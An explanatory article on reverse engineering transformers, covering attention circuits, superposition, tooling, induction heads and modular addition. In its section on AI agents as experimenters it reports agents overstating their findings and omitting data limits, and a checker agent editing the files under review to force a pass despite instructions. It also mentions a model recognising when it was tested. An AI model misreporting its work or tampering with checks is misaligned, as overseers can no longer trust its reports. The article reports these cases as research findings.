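# Reverse engineering transformers: tools, techniques and their limits

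## The parts of a transformer and what it means to reverse engineer one

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, including the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Given a stretch of text, it computes a score for every possible next piece of text. Engineers specify the architecture and the training procedure, but an automatic optimiser sets the weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what the network computes. The engineers therefore know every operation the model performs, but mostly don't know what those operations accomplish together. Reverse engineering a transformer means working that out from the weights and from the activations, the vectors of numbers that the network computes while processing an input. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, likened this to recovering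 readable source code from a compiled program. The field is usually called mechanistic interpretability. Studying outputs alone takes less work and is often enough, but two quite different internal procedures can produce the same outputs on every prompt in a test set.

People looked inside neural networks long before transformers existed. Hinton showed in 1986 that networks learn representations in which several units together encode a concept. Zeiler and Fergus visualised the layers of an image classifier in 2014, and over the next few years language researchers trained many probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property such as part of speech from activations. In 2020 Olah and colleagues proposed that image networks consist of interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms, and the 2021 framework extended this approach to transformers. *Understanding AI from the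 Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the longer history, much of which predates the field's name.

### One prompt, from tokens to logits

Given the prompt "keep this in", a good model of English should assign a high probability to "mind" as the next word. The model here is a decoder-only transformer, the kind that generates text, in which information flows only from earlier positions to later ones.

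A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, entries in a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 words and word fragments. Suppose each of the three words makes one token. (Tokenisers tend to merge a space onto the start of a word, so "Ralph" may be one token in mid-sentence but two, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. Some attention heads in small models deal with such splits.) The model then replaces each token with a column of its embedding matrix W_E, a vector of d numbers, where d runs from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

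That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. This prompt has three positions and so three running vectors, and the prediction comes from the last one, at "in". Each layer makes two additions:

x′ = x + Attn(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. Without it, the residual stream at "in" would contain no information about "keep", and the model's best guess would be whatever usually follows "in". Elhage and colleagues begin with a model that has no layers and can learn only statistics about pairs of adjacent tokens. Larger transformers also have this model's direct path from embedding to output, and it seems to help with pairs like "Barack" and "Obama".

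The MLP processes each position separately. In its original form it computes

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where σ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry on its own, for instance ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry after σ is a neuron, and an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, rewrite the same formula, leaving out the biases, as a sum over neurons. Every neuron has one vector that the layer compares with the residual stream and another that it adds to the stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron is active. This is why some researchers describe MLPs as a memory of keys and values, with the first vector detecting a pattern and the second supplying what goes with it.

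Newer models differ in the details, but their layers still add their outputs to a common stream. In Llama 3, groups of attention heads share keys and values, and the MLPs are gated, so a neuron's activation is the product of two values computed from the stream. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token through only a few of many parallel MLPs.

Before each attention or MLP block, and again before the output, the model normalises the residual stream. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Everything except the division can be folded into the weights of the next block. Analysts usually hold the divisor fixed at its value in the run they are studying. The accounting of contributions below is then exact for that run, but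 altering one component also changes the divisor and so rescales every other contribution.

Finally the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each vocabulary entry, turns the last state of the stream into logits, the scores that a softmax function converts to probabilities. Every step that wrote to the stream was an addition, so the final state is a sum:

x_final = x_0 + (outputs of all attention heads) + (outputs of all MLP layers)

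where x_0 is the embedding. Since W_U is linear, it can act on each term separately. Write u_mind for the row of W_U that belongs to "mind". The logit of "mind" is then u_mind · x_0, plus u_mind · (output) for each head and each MLP layer. Much of the practical work uses the logit difference, say the logit of "mind" minus the logit of "bay", because it cancels whatever raises both words equally. If that difference came to 3.0, an analyst could report that one head supplied 2.2 of it, the MLP layers 1.1 and everything else −0.3. (The numbers are invented.) The sum credits direct contributions only. An early head whose output changed where a later head attended would get nothing.

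### Where a head looks and what it copies

Attention heads carry "keep" to the last position. Textbooks describe a layer as stacking its heads' vectors together and multiplying the result by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that splitting this matrix into one block per head gives the same answer, and lets us treat each head as an independent unit that adds its own vector to the stream.

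A head has four small matrices. At position i it computes a query, W_Q x_i, and at every position j up to i a key, W_K x_j, and a value, W_V x_j. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, gives a score; a softmax over j turns the scores into attention weights A_ij that sum to one. The head then adds up the values in those proportions and maps the result back into the stream with W_O. Written with the intermediate vectors multiplied out, this is

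score_ij = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j / √d_head

output_i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The four matrices only ever act in two pairs. W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K determines where the head looks, and W_OV = W_O W_V determines what it copies from there and in what form. Queries and keys have no meaning separately: one could transform all the queries, apply the inverse transformation to the keys and get the same model. Both products are d by d, but their rank is at most the head's dimension, often 64 or 128, so a head works with a thin slice of the stream. (Ferrando and colleagues treat activations as rows rather than columns, which reverses the order to W_V W_O. The papers in this field do not agree on this, and it is a common source of mistakes. Models with rotary position encoding also insert a rotation between W_Qᵀ and W_K that depends on the distance between the positions.)

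In a toy model with one attention layer and no MLPs, multiplying the weight matrices together shows how each head relates tokens directly to other tokens. The matrix W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E has an entry for every pair of vocabulary items. One entry, for example, gives how strongly a head at "in" attends to an earlier "keep". The matrix W_U W_OV W_E gives how much attending to "keep" raises the logit of "mind". Elhage and colleagues call the resulting pattern, keep … in → mind, a skip-trigram.

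The split also reveals an error that such a model cannot easily avoid. Suppose one head handles both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK matrix makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV matrix then raises the probability of "mind" and "bay". But the OV matrix's effect doesn't depend on whether the current token is "in" or "at", so the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in the weights of their one-layer models. The errors look arbitrary from the model's outputs alone, but they follow directly from the head's separate QK and OV matrices.

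The two halves of an attention head can be studied separately because one can run the model, record the attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen. In an attention-only model, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens. Additional layers complicate the QK half. A second-layer head computes its queries and keys from a residual stream that already contains the outputs of first-layer heads, so which positions it attends to can depend on the information those heads moved. Induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, rely on this dependence.

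### Neurons, features and circuits

The parts described so far come from the architecture, and they may not be the best units for an explanation. Some, such as the individual coordinates of the residual stream, are not even candidates. If we rotated the whole stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would compute the same function (again setting normalisation aside). So there is no reason to expect the 17th coordinate to mean anything. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, so a rotation would change the function. Researchers say that these neurons form a privileged basis. It is therefore sensible to ask what a neuron means, though there may not be a simple answer.

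A single unit often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic. They are therefore interested in features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the model represents, whatever units it uses to do so. No definition of a feature satisfies everyone. Barez and colleagues ask for a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects behaviour related to it, and they warn that any such structure may be only one of several that represent the same concept.

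Usually people take a feature to be a direction. Under this linear representation hypothesis an activation h is approximately a weighted sum,

h ≈ f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_n w_n

where w_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is how strongly it is present. Word embeddings give a concrete case. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), the vector for "tie" is a combination of more basic directions, the most important of which lie close to words for clothing and for competition records. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the text; only the step from feature values to the activation has to be linear. The weak form of the hypothesis, that some concepts work this way, has a lot of support from probes and from experiments that add a direction and change behaviour. The strong form, that all of them do, has known counterexamples, among them quantities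 that vary along curves and concepts that take up several dimensions.

A circuit is a subset of components or features, with their connections, that is said to carry out one behaviour. The embedding, the unembedding and the head that attends from "in" to "keep" and raises the score of "mind" would together form a very small circuit. Some researchers look for a circuit that covers a whole dataset of similar prompts, while others look for one that explains a single prediction.

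### Superposition and its toy model

If features are directions, a model can have no more of them than it has dimensions unless they overlap. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers, which all write to the residual stream, outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1. The superposition hypothesis is that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, which causes some interference between features.

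Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a trained network can do this. Their inputs are artificial lists of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m dimensions and recover it:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here Wx is the compressed vector, and column i of W is the direction w_i assigned to feature i. Multiplying by Wᵀ reads each feature back by taking the dot product of the compressed vector with that feature's direction. The bias b shifts the readings and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. Without the ReLU, the best solution gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and drops the others, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, the network does the same when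 features are usually present, but keeps more of them when they are rare.

Five equally important features in two dimensions, each present 5% of the time, form a regular pentagon. If their directions have length one, neighbouring directions, which are 72 degrees apart, have a dot product of cos 72° ≈ 0.31. Directions two steps apart, at 144 degrees, have a dot product of about −0.81. With no bias, the readings after the ReLU are as follows.

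| Features present, each at value 1 | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature present, the ReLU sets both large negative overlaps to zero, leaving a reading of 0.31 on each neighbour. A negative bias can remove those readings too. If the directions have length 1.20 and the bias is −0.45, a feature at value 1 reads exactly 1 and its neighbours read 0. But weaker values shrink. A feature at 0.5 reads about 0.28, and anything below 0.31 disappears. The trained networks fall in between, with a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions.

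When two features are present at once, the strongest reading can be for a feature that is absent, as with feature 2 in the last row of the table. The scheme still works because features rarely occur together. If each is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more of the five are present in about 2% of inputs. At 50% each, that figure would be 81%, and the network does better to represent two features without interference and drop the other three.

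The nonlinear readout makes a large difference. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) study an even smaller case, two on-or-off features stored in one dimension as +1 and −1. A ReLU readout recovers about 95% of each feature's variance when each is present 5% of the time, and approaches 100% as they become rarer. The best linear readout recovers only 50%, however rare the features are. So a linear probe can do badly on a feature that the model stores in a usable form.

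None of this establishes that large language models use superposition. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones. They chose the toy model's features and could check each one, but nobody has a list of a language model's features. Polysemantic neurons, once the main reason to believe the hypothesis, are weak evidence for it. If two features at right angles to each other are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Lecomte and colleagues also showed in 2024 that training can produce polysemantic neurons even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. To show superposition, researchers would need to recover more features than there are dimensions.

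The hypothesis nevertheless motivated much of the field's later tooling, particularly sparse autoencoders, which try to undo the packing. Some researchers now dispute the hypothesis. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence, while Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons (*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, 2026).

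### Three aims and the evidence for each

People can mean different things when they say they want to understand a model, and results that serve one purpose get quoted in support of another.

Some researchers want to predict or change a behaviour. They might want a detector that fires when a model is about to use an idiom, or a way to suppress idioms. The relevant evidence is whether the detector works on text unlike the text used to build it, whether the intervention changes only what it should, and whether either beats something simpler, such as reading the output or rewording the prompt. They don't need an account of the mechanism, and they can't infer one from success. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Hänni and colleagues showing that in suitable one-layer MLPs with random weights, a linear readout can already recover whether any given pair of input features is present together.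 A probe for such a pair would therefore succeed on a network that had learned nothing. Conversely, Barez and colleagues note that correctly identifying a mechanism does not guarantee control, partly because other components can compensate when someone disables one.

Others want to state the algorithm behind one behaviour. They need to name the components, say what each one does and test the claim by intervening. A common standard is that a circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on a set of prompts that exercise the behaviour. This standard is fairly weak, since a circuit can give the right answers by a different route from the full model. Shi and colleagues give the highest of their six levels of evidence only to accounts that predict the results of changes nobody used in building them. For example, if one skip-trigram head really produces "mind" by the route described above,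 then it should still raise the model's score for "mind" when "in" is changed to "at", provided it attends to "keep" from both words. Someone who knew only that the model completes the idiom correctly would have no reason to expect this. Even a circuit that passes such a test may be incomplete, because a second mechanism can produce the same answer in parallel. Most circuit methods also explain only the choice of a single token, not a behaviour that unfolds over a paragraph.

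The most demanding aim is to explain the whole model, not just behaviours that happen to have a clean explanation. The account has to cover every component on the full range of inputs, include a measurement of whatever it leaves unexplained, and be short enough for a person to use. The last requirement is hard to meet even in the simplest case. Elhage and colleagues could write out their one-layer attention-only models entirely as tables relating tokens to tokens, and concluded that no algorithmic mystery was left. But each head's OV table alone has about 2.5 billion entries, and they compared the resulting understanding to what someone gets from looking at a giant linear regression or a large database.

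## Choosing the model, the behaviour, the measurement and the software

A researcher who wants to state the algorithm behind a behaviour needs a behaviour small enough to explain. The best-known example is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a good model continues with "Mary". The behaviour is narrow enough that one sentence template, filled with different names, generates all the examples needed. Capable models get it right almost every time, so there is probably a definite mechanism to find. The answer is a single token, so one number at the last position can measure it. Refusal of harmful requests is much harder to study. A researcher might reduce it to whether the reply begins with "Sure" or "Sorry", but might then explain only how the model chooses the first word.

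The sensible default is the smallest model that performs the behaviour reliably. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) collects six circuit analyses from the literature, five of them on models with fewer than 400 million parameters. Those five circuits contain 8 to 27 attention heads. The sixth, in LLaMA-7B, tracks which object is in which box and contains 64 heads. But some behaviours don't occur in small models. *vLLM-Lens*, which introduces a tool for very large models, cites a finding by Read and colleagues that the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 could recognise when it was being tested. They did not find this ability in smaller models.

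### Matched prompts

Most experiments compare two runs of the model. For the IOI example, the second prompt would be the same sentence but end with "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer. Both prompts contain the two names in the same order, and in both the next word should be a name. Only one word differs between the prompts, so any difference between the activations must come from that word. Researchers can then replace an activation in one run with its value from the other (activation patching) and see whether the answer changes.

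Changing the second "John" to "Alice" instead would remove the repetition, and neither "Mary" nor "John" would be the better answer. That pair of prompts tests whether repetition matters at all, which is a different question. The original and replacement words should have the same number of tokens. Replacing a one-token name with a three-token name shifts every later position by two, so the runs no longer line up. Half of the prompts should begin "When John and Mary", because otherwise a head that always copies the first name would appear to solve the task.

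Pairs like this are easy to write from a template but hard to make from existing exam questions. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the practical bottleneck that has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks.

### Why the logit difference

Suppose that "Mary", "John" and "the" share practically all of the probability for the next token. An analyst removes two heads, one at a time. (The numbers are invented.)

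| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit of "the" | Probability of "Mary" | Top token | "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4 | 1 | 3 | 71% | Mary | 3 |
| Without head A | 2 | −1 | 3 | 27% | the | 3 |
| Without head B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 58% | Mary | 1 |

Head B determines most of the model's choice between the two names, but removing it doesn't change accuracy at all. Head A raises the logits of both names equally and so plays no part in the choice, yet probability and accuracy both make it look like the important head. Probability is also insensitive when the model is confident. With only two candidates, a fall in the logit difference from 8 to 5 lowers the probability only from 99.97% to 99.3%.

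The logit difference has its own limitation, since it misses the effect of head A. Comparing the logits of "Mary" and "the" is a better way to study why the model predicts a name at all. The logit difference can also grow because the wrong answer's logit fell while the right answer's stayed the same, so recording both logits separately is useful.

### Hooks, caches and folded weights

Researchers access activations with hooks, which are functions that run whenever the computation reaches a chosen point, such as the output of layer 5. A hook can copy the activation there or replace it. The saved copies make up a cache. In TransformerLens, a widely used library, one command runs a prompt and returns the logits and a cache of activations, and another runs the prompt with any edits the user's hooks make.

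Some libraries also rewrite the weights before the analysis. Write the output of LayerNorm as γ ⊙ x̂ + β, where x̂ is the normalised residual stream, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and γ and β are the learned scale and shift. The next block multiplies the result by a matrix W and adds a bias b:

W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β) + b = (W diag(γ)) x̂ + (Wβ + b)

W diag(γ) can replace the matrix W, and Wβ + b can replace the bias b. This removes the learned scale γ and shift β without changing the output. It matters to anyone who reads weights directly. If a row of W is (1, 4) and γ is (2, 0.5), the second input appears to count four times as much as the first in the raw weights, but the folded row is (2, 2), so both inputs count equally.

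TransformerLens can also centre weights. LayerNorm discards the mean of the stream, so the software can subtract that mean from everything a component writes. RMSNorm keeps the mean, so this step would change a model that uses it. TransformerLens can also subtract one common vector from every row of the unembedding, which shifts all logits by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Versions 1 and 2 did the folding and centring by default. Version 3 does them only on request, according to its migration guide, so an old notebook can produce different intermediate numbers after an upgrade even though the model's predictions are the same.

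The upgrade also changed where the model comes from. Earlier versions rewrote every supported architecture in the library's own code. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, describes any divergence from the original on Hugging Face, where open models are usually published, as a hidden source of bugs. Even a correct copy can give slightly different outputs, because low-precision arithmetic rounds differently when operations run in a different order. Models that send each token to a few of many parallel MLPs can amplify the rounding, since a tiny difference may send a token to another MLP. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the error in the logits of Mixtral, a model of this kind, has a standard deviation of about 0.002 in half precision. An error of that size hardly matters for a logit difference of 3, but it does matter when ranking heads by effects of a few thousandths.

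Version 3 wraps the original Hugging Face model and attaches hooks to it. Software across the field still has bugs. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, reports comparing a new engine with others on more than 50 models and finding several incorrect outputs from the others, which Lin's team helped to fix. Comparing the logits with the original model's on a few prompts takes a minute and is worth doing before any experiment.

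### What the main libraries do

Several of the tools below work with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) or transcoders. SAEs are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, and transcoders are sparse networks that approximate what MLP layers compute. Attribution graphs show how strongly the active features contributed to each other and to the output for one prompt.

| Tool | Main use | Where it stops |
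|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Reading and editing activations under uniform names | No built-in circuit search |
| nnsight with NDIF | Reading and editing PyTorch models, locally or on a remote server | Remote use covers only the models NDIF hosts |
| pyvene | Defining interventions that others can reuse, including trainable ones | The user supplies the task and the evaluation |
| SAELens | Training and analysing SAEs | Does not trace circuits |
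| Neuronpedia | Browsing features, steering and viewing graphs on a website | Only models and features on the site |
| circuit-tracer | Building attribution graphs | Needs transcoders trained for the model |
| CLT-Forge | Training transcoders that span layers, and building graphs from them | Training is expensive |
| CircuitKIT | Finding, evaluating and applying circuits | Runs on the older TransformerLens 2 |

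TransformerLens 3.0 came out in April 2026 with support for 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, but no settled way of loading a model across several GPUs. With nnsight, the user writes an experiment on a laptop and sends it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), whose servers run it and return the results. NDIF says the servers can run models as large as Llama 3.1 405B. Its *Get Started* page describes the service as free and open for public use, but only users in the United States have access, according to *Remote Execution*, a guide for lmprobe, a probing library built on nnsight. pyvene can wrap a model loaded through nnsight, but in *NDIF Integration* its developers described remote execution as under construction.

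SAELens reached version 6 in July 2025 and added a benchmark of 16,000 synthetic features in April 2026. The true features are known in this benchmark, so users can check whether an SAE finds them. Neuronpedia announced the benchmark together with circuit-tracer's support for a newer kind of transcoder. Neuronpedia keeps adding models, and in June 2026 it released a viewer for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

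Seth and colleagues built CircuitKIT, a toolkit with thirteen algorithms for finding circuits. They have tested six of the algorithms across the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and the other seven only on IOI in GPT-2. CircuitKIT can generate the second prompt in a pair from a template, and two of its algorithms don't need a second prompt. It also scores each circuit in six ways, because changing how the rest of the model is removed can reverse the ranking of two discovery methods.

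### What caching costs

Take a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and a residual stream of width 4,096, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Each number takes 2 bytes. Saving one residual-stream vector per layer and position requires

32 × 1,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.26 GB

An attention pattern has one weight for every pair of positions, so saving all of them requires

32 × 32 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 2.05 GB

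The space needed to store the residual stream grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, while the space for the attention patterns grows with its square. At 10,000 tokens, the stream takes 2.6 GB and the patterns take 205 GB. In this model, the attention patterns take more space than the residual stream for any prompt longer than 128 tokens. An analysis that uses the stream only at the last position needs to store just a quarter of a megabyte per prompt.

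Training an SAE takes far more data. For one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a very large open model, Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* reports that activations for 3 billion tokens take up about 33 TB after compression. Collecting them at 100 tokens per second would take 347 days. CLT-Forge can store activations at lower precision. Jin and Harrasse, in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, report that 8-bit storage with compression takes 4 to 7 times less space than 16-bit numbers, and that storing activations in such reduced forms lowers reconstruction quality by 2–3%. They needed eight GPUs to train 1.5 million features for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model by current standards.

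A tool's speed also limits what people can study. vLLM-Lens, which adds hooks to the fast inference program vLLM, extracted one layer's activations from a 30-billion-parameter model about 45 times faster than TransformerLens and 11 times faster than nnsight 0.6.3. Its developers ran the comparison on the cluster they had tuned it for, and a forthcoming nnsight version closes most of the gap on one GPU. They also used vLLM-Lens to test three lie-detecting probes on Kimi K2.5 in under five minutes, using 16 GPUs. It reads and edits only the residual stream, so anyone studying individual heads has to extend it or use another tool. Lin's interp-engine also builds on vLLM and offers 34 kinds of hook point.

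### Closed models

None of this software helps with a model whose weights are private. Outsiders can send prompts and read replies through an ordinary commercial API. If the API also returns log-probabilities for both candidate words, they can measure the logit difference, because log p("Mary") − log p("John") equals the difference between the two logits. But they can't read an activation, remove a head or train an SAE on the model's internal states. They can look at results the company publishes, such as the attribution graphs Anthropic made for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Neuronpedia displays, but they can't compute a graph for a new prompt without the weights.

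A company could in principle keep its model's weights private and still let outsiders run experiments on the model through its servers, as NDIF does with open models. Bucknall and Trager proposed this kind of access in 2023. Until companies offer it, outsiders have to study open models and argue that the results also apply to closed ones.

### AI agents as experimenters

Since the tools are code libraries and the results are mostly numbers, an AI agent can do much of this work. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent proposed hypotheses, wrote new prompts and ran its own experiments, making about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 judged that the agent's descriptions often matched the human experts'. But Claude did about as well when it received a fixed set of results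 and answered once.

The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. When asked about IOI without any experiments, Opus 4.1 listed the circuit from memory, including the numbers of individual heads. To test how much the data mattered, the researchers mixed shuffled results into the real ones. Performance dropped sharply only after the shuffled share passed 70%. So the agent used its data, but its robustness below 70% could come from memory or from the remaining real results.

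In some disagreements between the agent and experts, the evidence supported the agent. Experts had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, and in a follow-up on 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

Haklay and colleagues therefore also tried a check that needs no expert answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the output. They scored each grouping of heads from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads were more interchangeable within their group than with outsiders. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups scored −0.28. The agent found some structure, but much less than the experts. Opus 4.1 dates from 2025 and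 much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests how well ten newer agents find features for 20 concepts among more than 131,000 features in Gemma 2 9B. It scores the chosen features by when they activate and what happens when they are used for steering, so an agent cannot easily score well by recalling a published paper.

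When agents run whole projects, the write-up can be much better than the experiment. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 projects by agents and 10 by people. In one replication of IOI, the agent concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit's logit difference was −4.2% of the full model's, which means that on average the circuit gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the right one. Another agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72. In a third project, removing the supposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

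More than 90% of the 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility check. That figure includes the human projects, and the checklist covers minor faults such as redundant code, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how many conclusions were wrong. The human repositories also had gaps, such as missing code for a published experiment.

Bai and colleagues did most of this checking with another agent, which reran the code. It found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, plus 51 that they had missed. It usually took under half an hour to check an agent's project, while people averaged 2.2 hours per project overall. The comparison is rough because each project had only one reviewer, drawn from three of the paper's authors. The benefit of rerunning the code is clearer, since agreement with the reviewers exceeded 80% when the checker did so and fell to about 45% when it could only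 read. In early runs, the checker sometimes edited the files under review to justify a pass, despite instructions not to, until the researchers restricted its access.

Outsiders can repeat such checks only if the project's records are available. Of the research systems surveyed in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), which extends well beyond interpretability, 83% release their code but only 38% release the random seeds and execution logs needed to check whether a reported number came from the run.

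## Deriving the algorithm from the weights of a small model

A model's weights determine what it does on every prompt, whereas an experiment covers only the prompts tested. In a few very small transformers, researchers have worked out the algorithm mostly by multiplying weight matrices.

### Tables of tokens

The model with no layers computes its logits from one table, W_U W_E, which has an entry for every pair of tokens. Training brings each entry close to the log-probability that one token in the pair follows the other.

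Adding one attention layer without an MLP adds one more table per head. If the attention weights A_ij are held fixed, Elhage and colleagues can multiply out the layers and write the logits at position i as a sum of separate paths:

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A_ij^h (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

Here t_j is a vector with a 1 for the token at position j and zeros elsewhere. The first term is the earlier table of pairs, and each head h contributes its skip-trigrams. One of them, Israel … K → nes, reflects the fact that Israel's parliament is called the Knesset. Most heads use much of their capacity for copying. When such a head attends to a token, it makes that token more likely to come next.

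The heads' tables are too large to read, so Elhage and colleagues summarised each one by its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some weighted group of tokens raises its own logits. Random matrices have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but 10 of the 12 heads they examined had mostly positive eigenvalues. This is good evidence that those heads copy tokens, but it doesn't prove it. For example, the two-token table with rows (3, 2.5) and (−1.5, −1) has two positive eigenvalues, 1.5 and 0.5, but the second token lowers its own logit.

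### How two heads make an induction head

If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, B is a good guess for the next token. One attention layer can't implement this rule for arbitrary tokens, because the key at B depends only on B and its position, so no head can detect that B came after A.

Two layers are enough. Write e_A for the embedding of A.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at B attends to A and adds W_OV^prev e_A to the residual stream at B.
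2. In the second layer, the induction head at the later A computes its query from e_A. Its key at B now includes the information about A, so the attention score contains the term e_Aᵀ W_QK^ind W_OV^prev e_A.
3. If this term is large, the induction head attends to B, and its OV matrix raises the logit of B.

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, since one head's output changes another head's keys. As an invented example, suppose the matching position scores 8 and 99 other positions score 0. The softmax then gives B about 97% of the attention. When nothing matches, the head attends to the first token of the text. Its value vector there is small, so the head adds little.

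This account can be checked against the weights. If it is right, the matrix W_Eᵀ W_QK^ind W_OV^prev W_E should score identical tokens highly and the head's OV table should copy tokens, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. They did for every induction head in the model. The heads should also work on any tokens, including a random sequence that repeats. Elhage and colleagues tested them on such sequences, and the heads attended to the predicted positions.

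They later found a bug in the software behind their diagram of which heads compose. The corrected diagram still shows the previous-token head, but it also shows two of the induction heads relying on a head that attends to the last several tokens. So although the two-head circuit is the simplest way to build an induction head, even this toy model contained something slightly more complicated.

### Addition modulo 113

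Attention-only models have no MLP. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. The model takes two numbers a and b from 0 to 112, followed by an equals sign, and should output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

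The network represents each number as an angle on several circles. Write w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k is the circle's frequency. The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention and MLP layers combine them:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For each candidate answer c, the output weights contain the fixed numbers cos(wc) and sin(wc). Multiplying and adding gives

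cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

This equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c, so one frequency is enough in principle. But because 113 is prime, for any k some wrong answer is only 2π/113 away from the right one on the circle. That answer scores cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.9985, about 0.0015 less than the right one. For k = 14, it is the answer that is off by 8, because 14 × 8 = 112, one less than 113.

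The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that does well on one circle usually does badly on another:

| Error in c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

With equal weights on the five waves, the highest-scoring wrong answer is off by 16, and the gap between its score and the right answer's is 2.41, up from 0.0015 with one wave. To put the right answer 10 logits ahead, a network with one frequency would have to multiply its wave by about 6,500, while a network with all five would need a factor of only about 4. Training included weight decay, which penalises large weights and so strongly discourages the single-frequency solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract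 Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proves that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus gives a reasonable gap, and reports that networks rarely learn to use just one.

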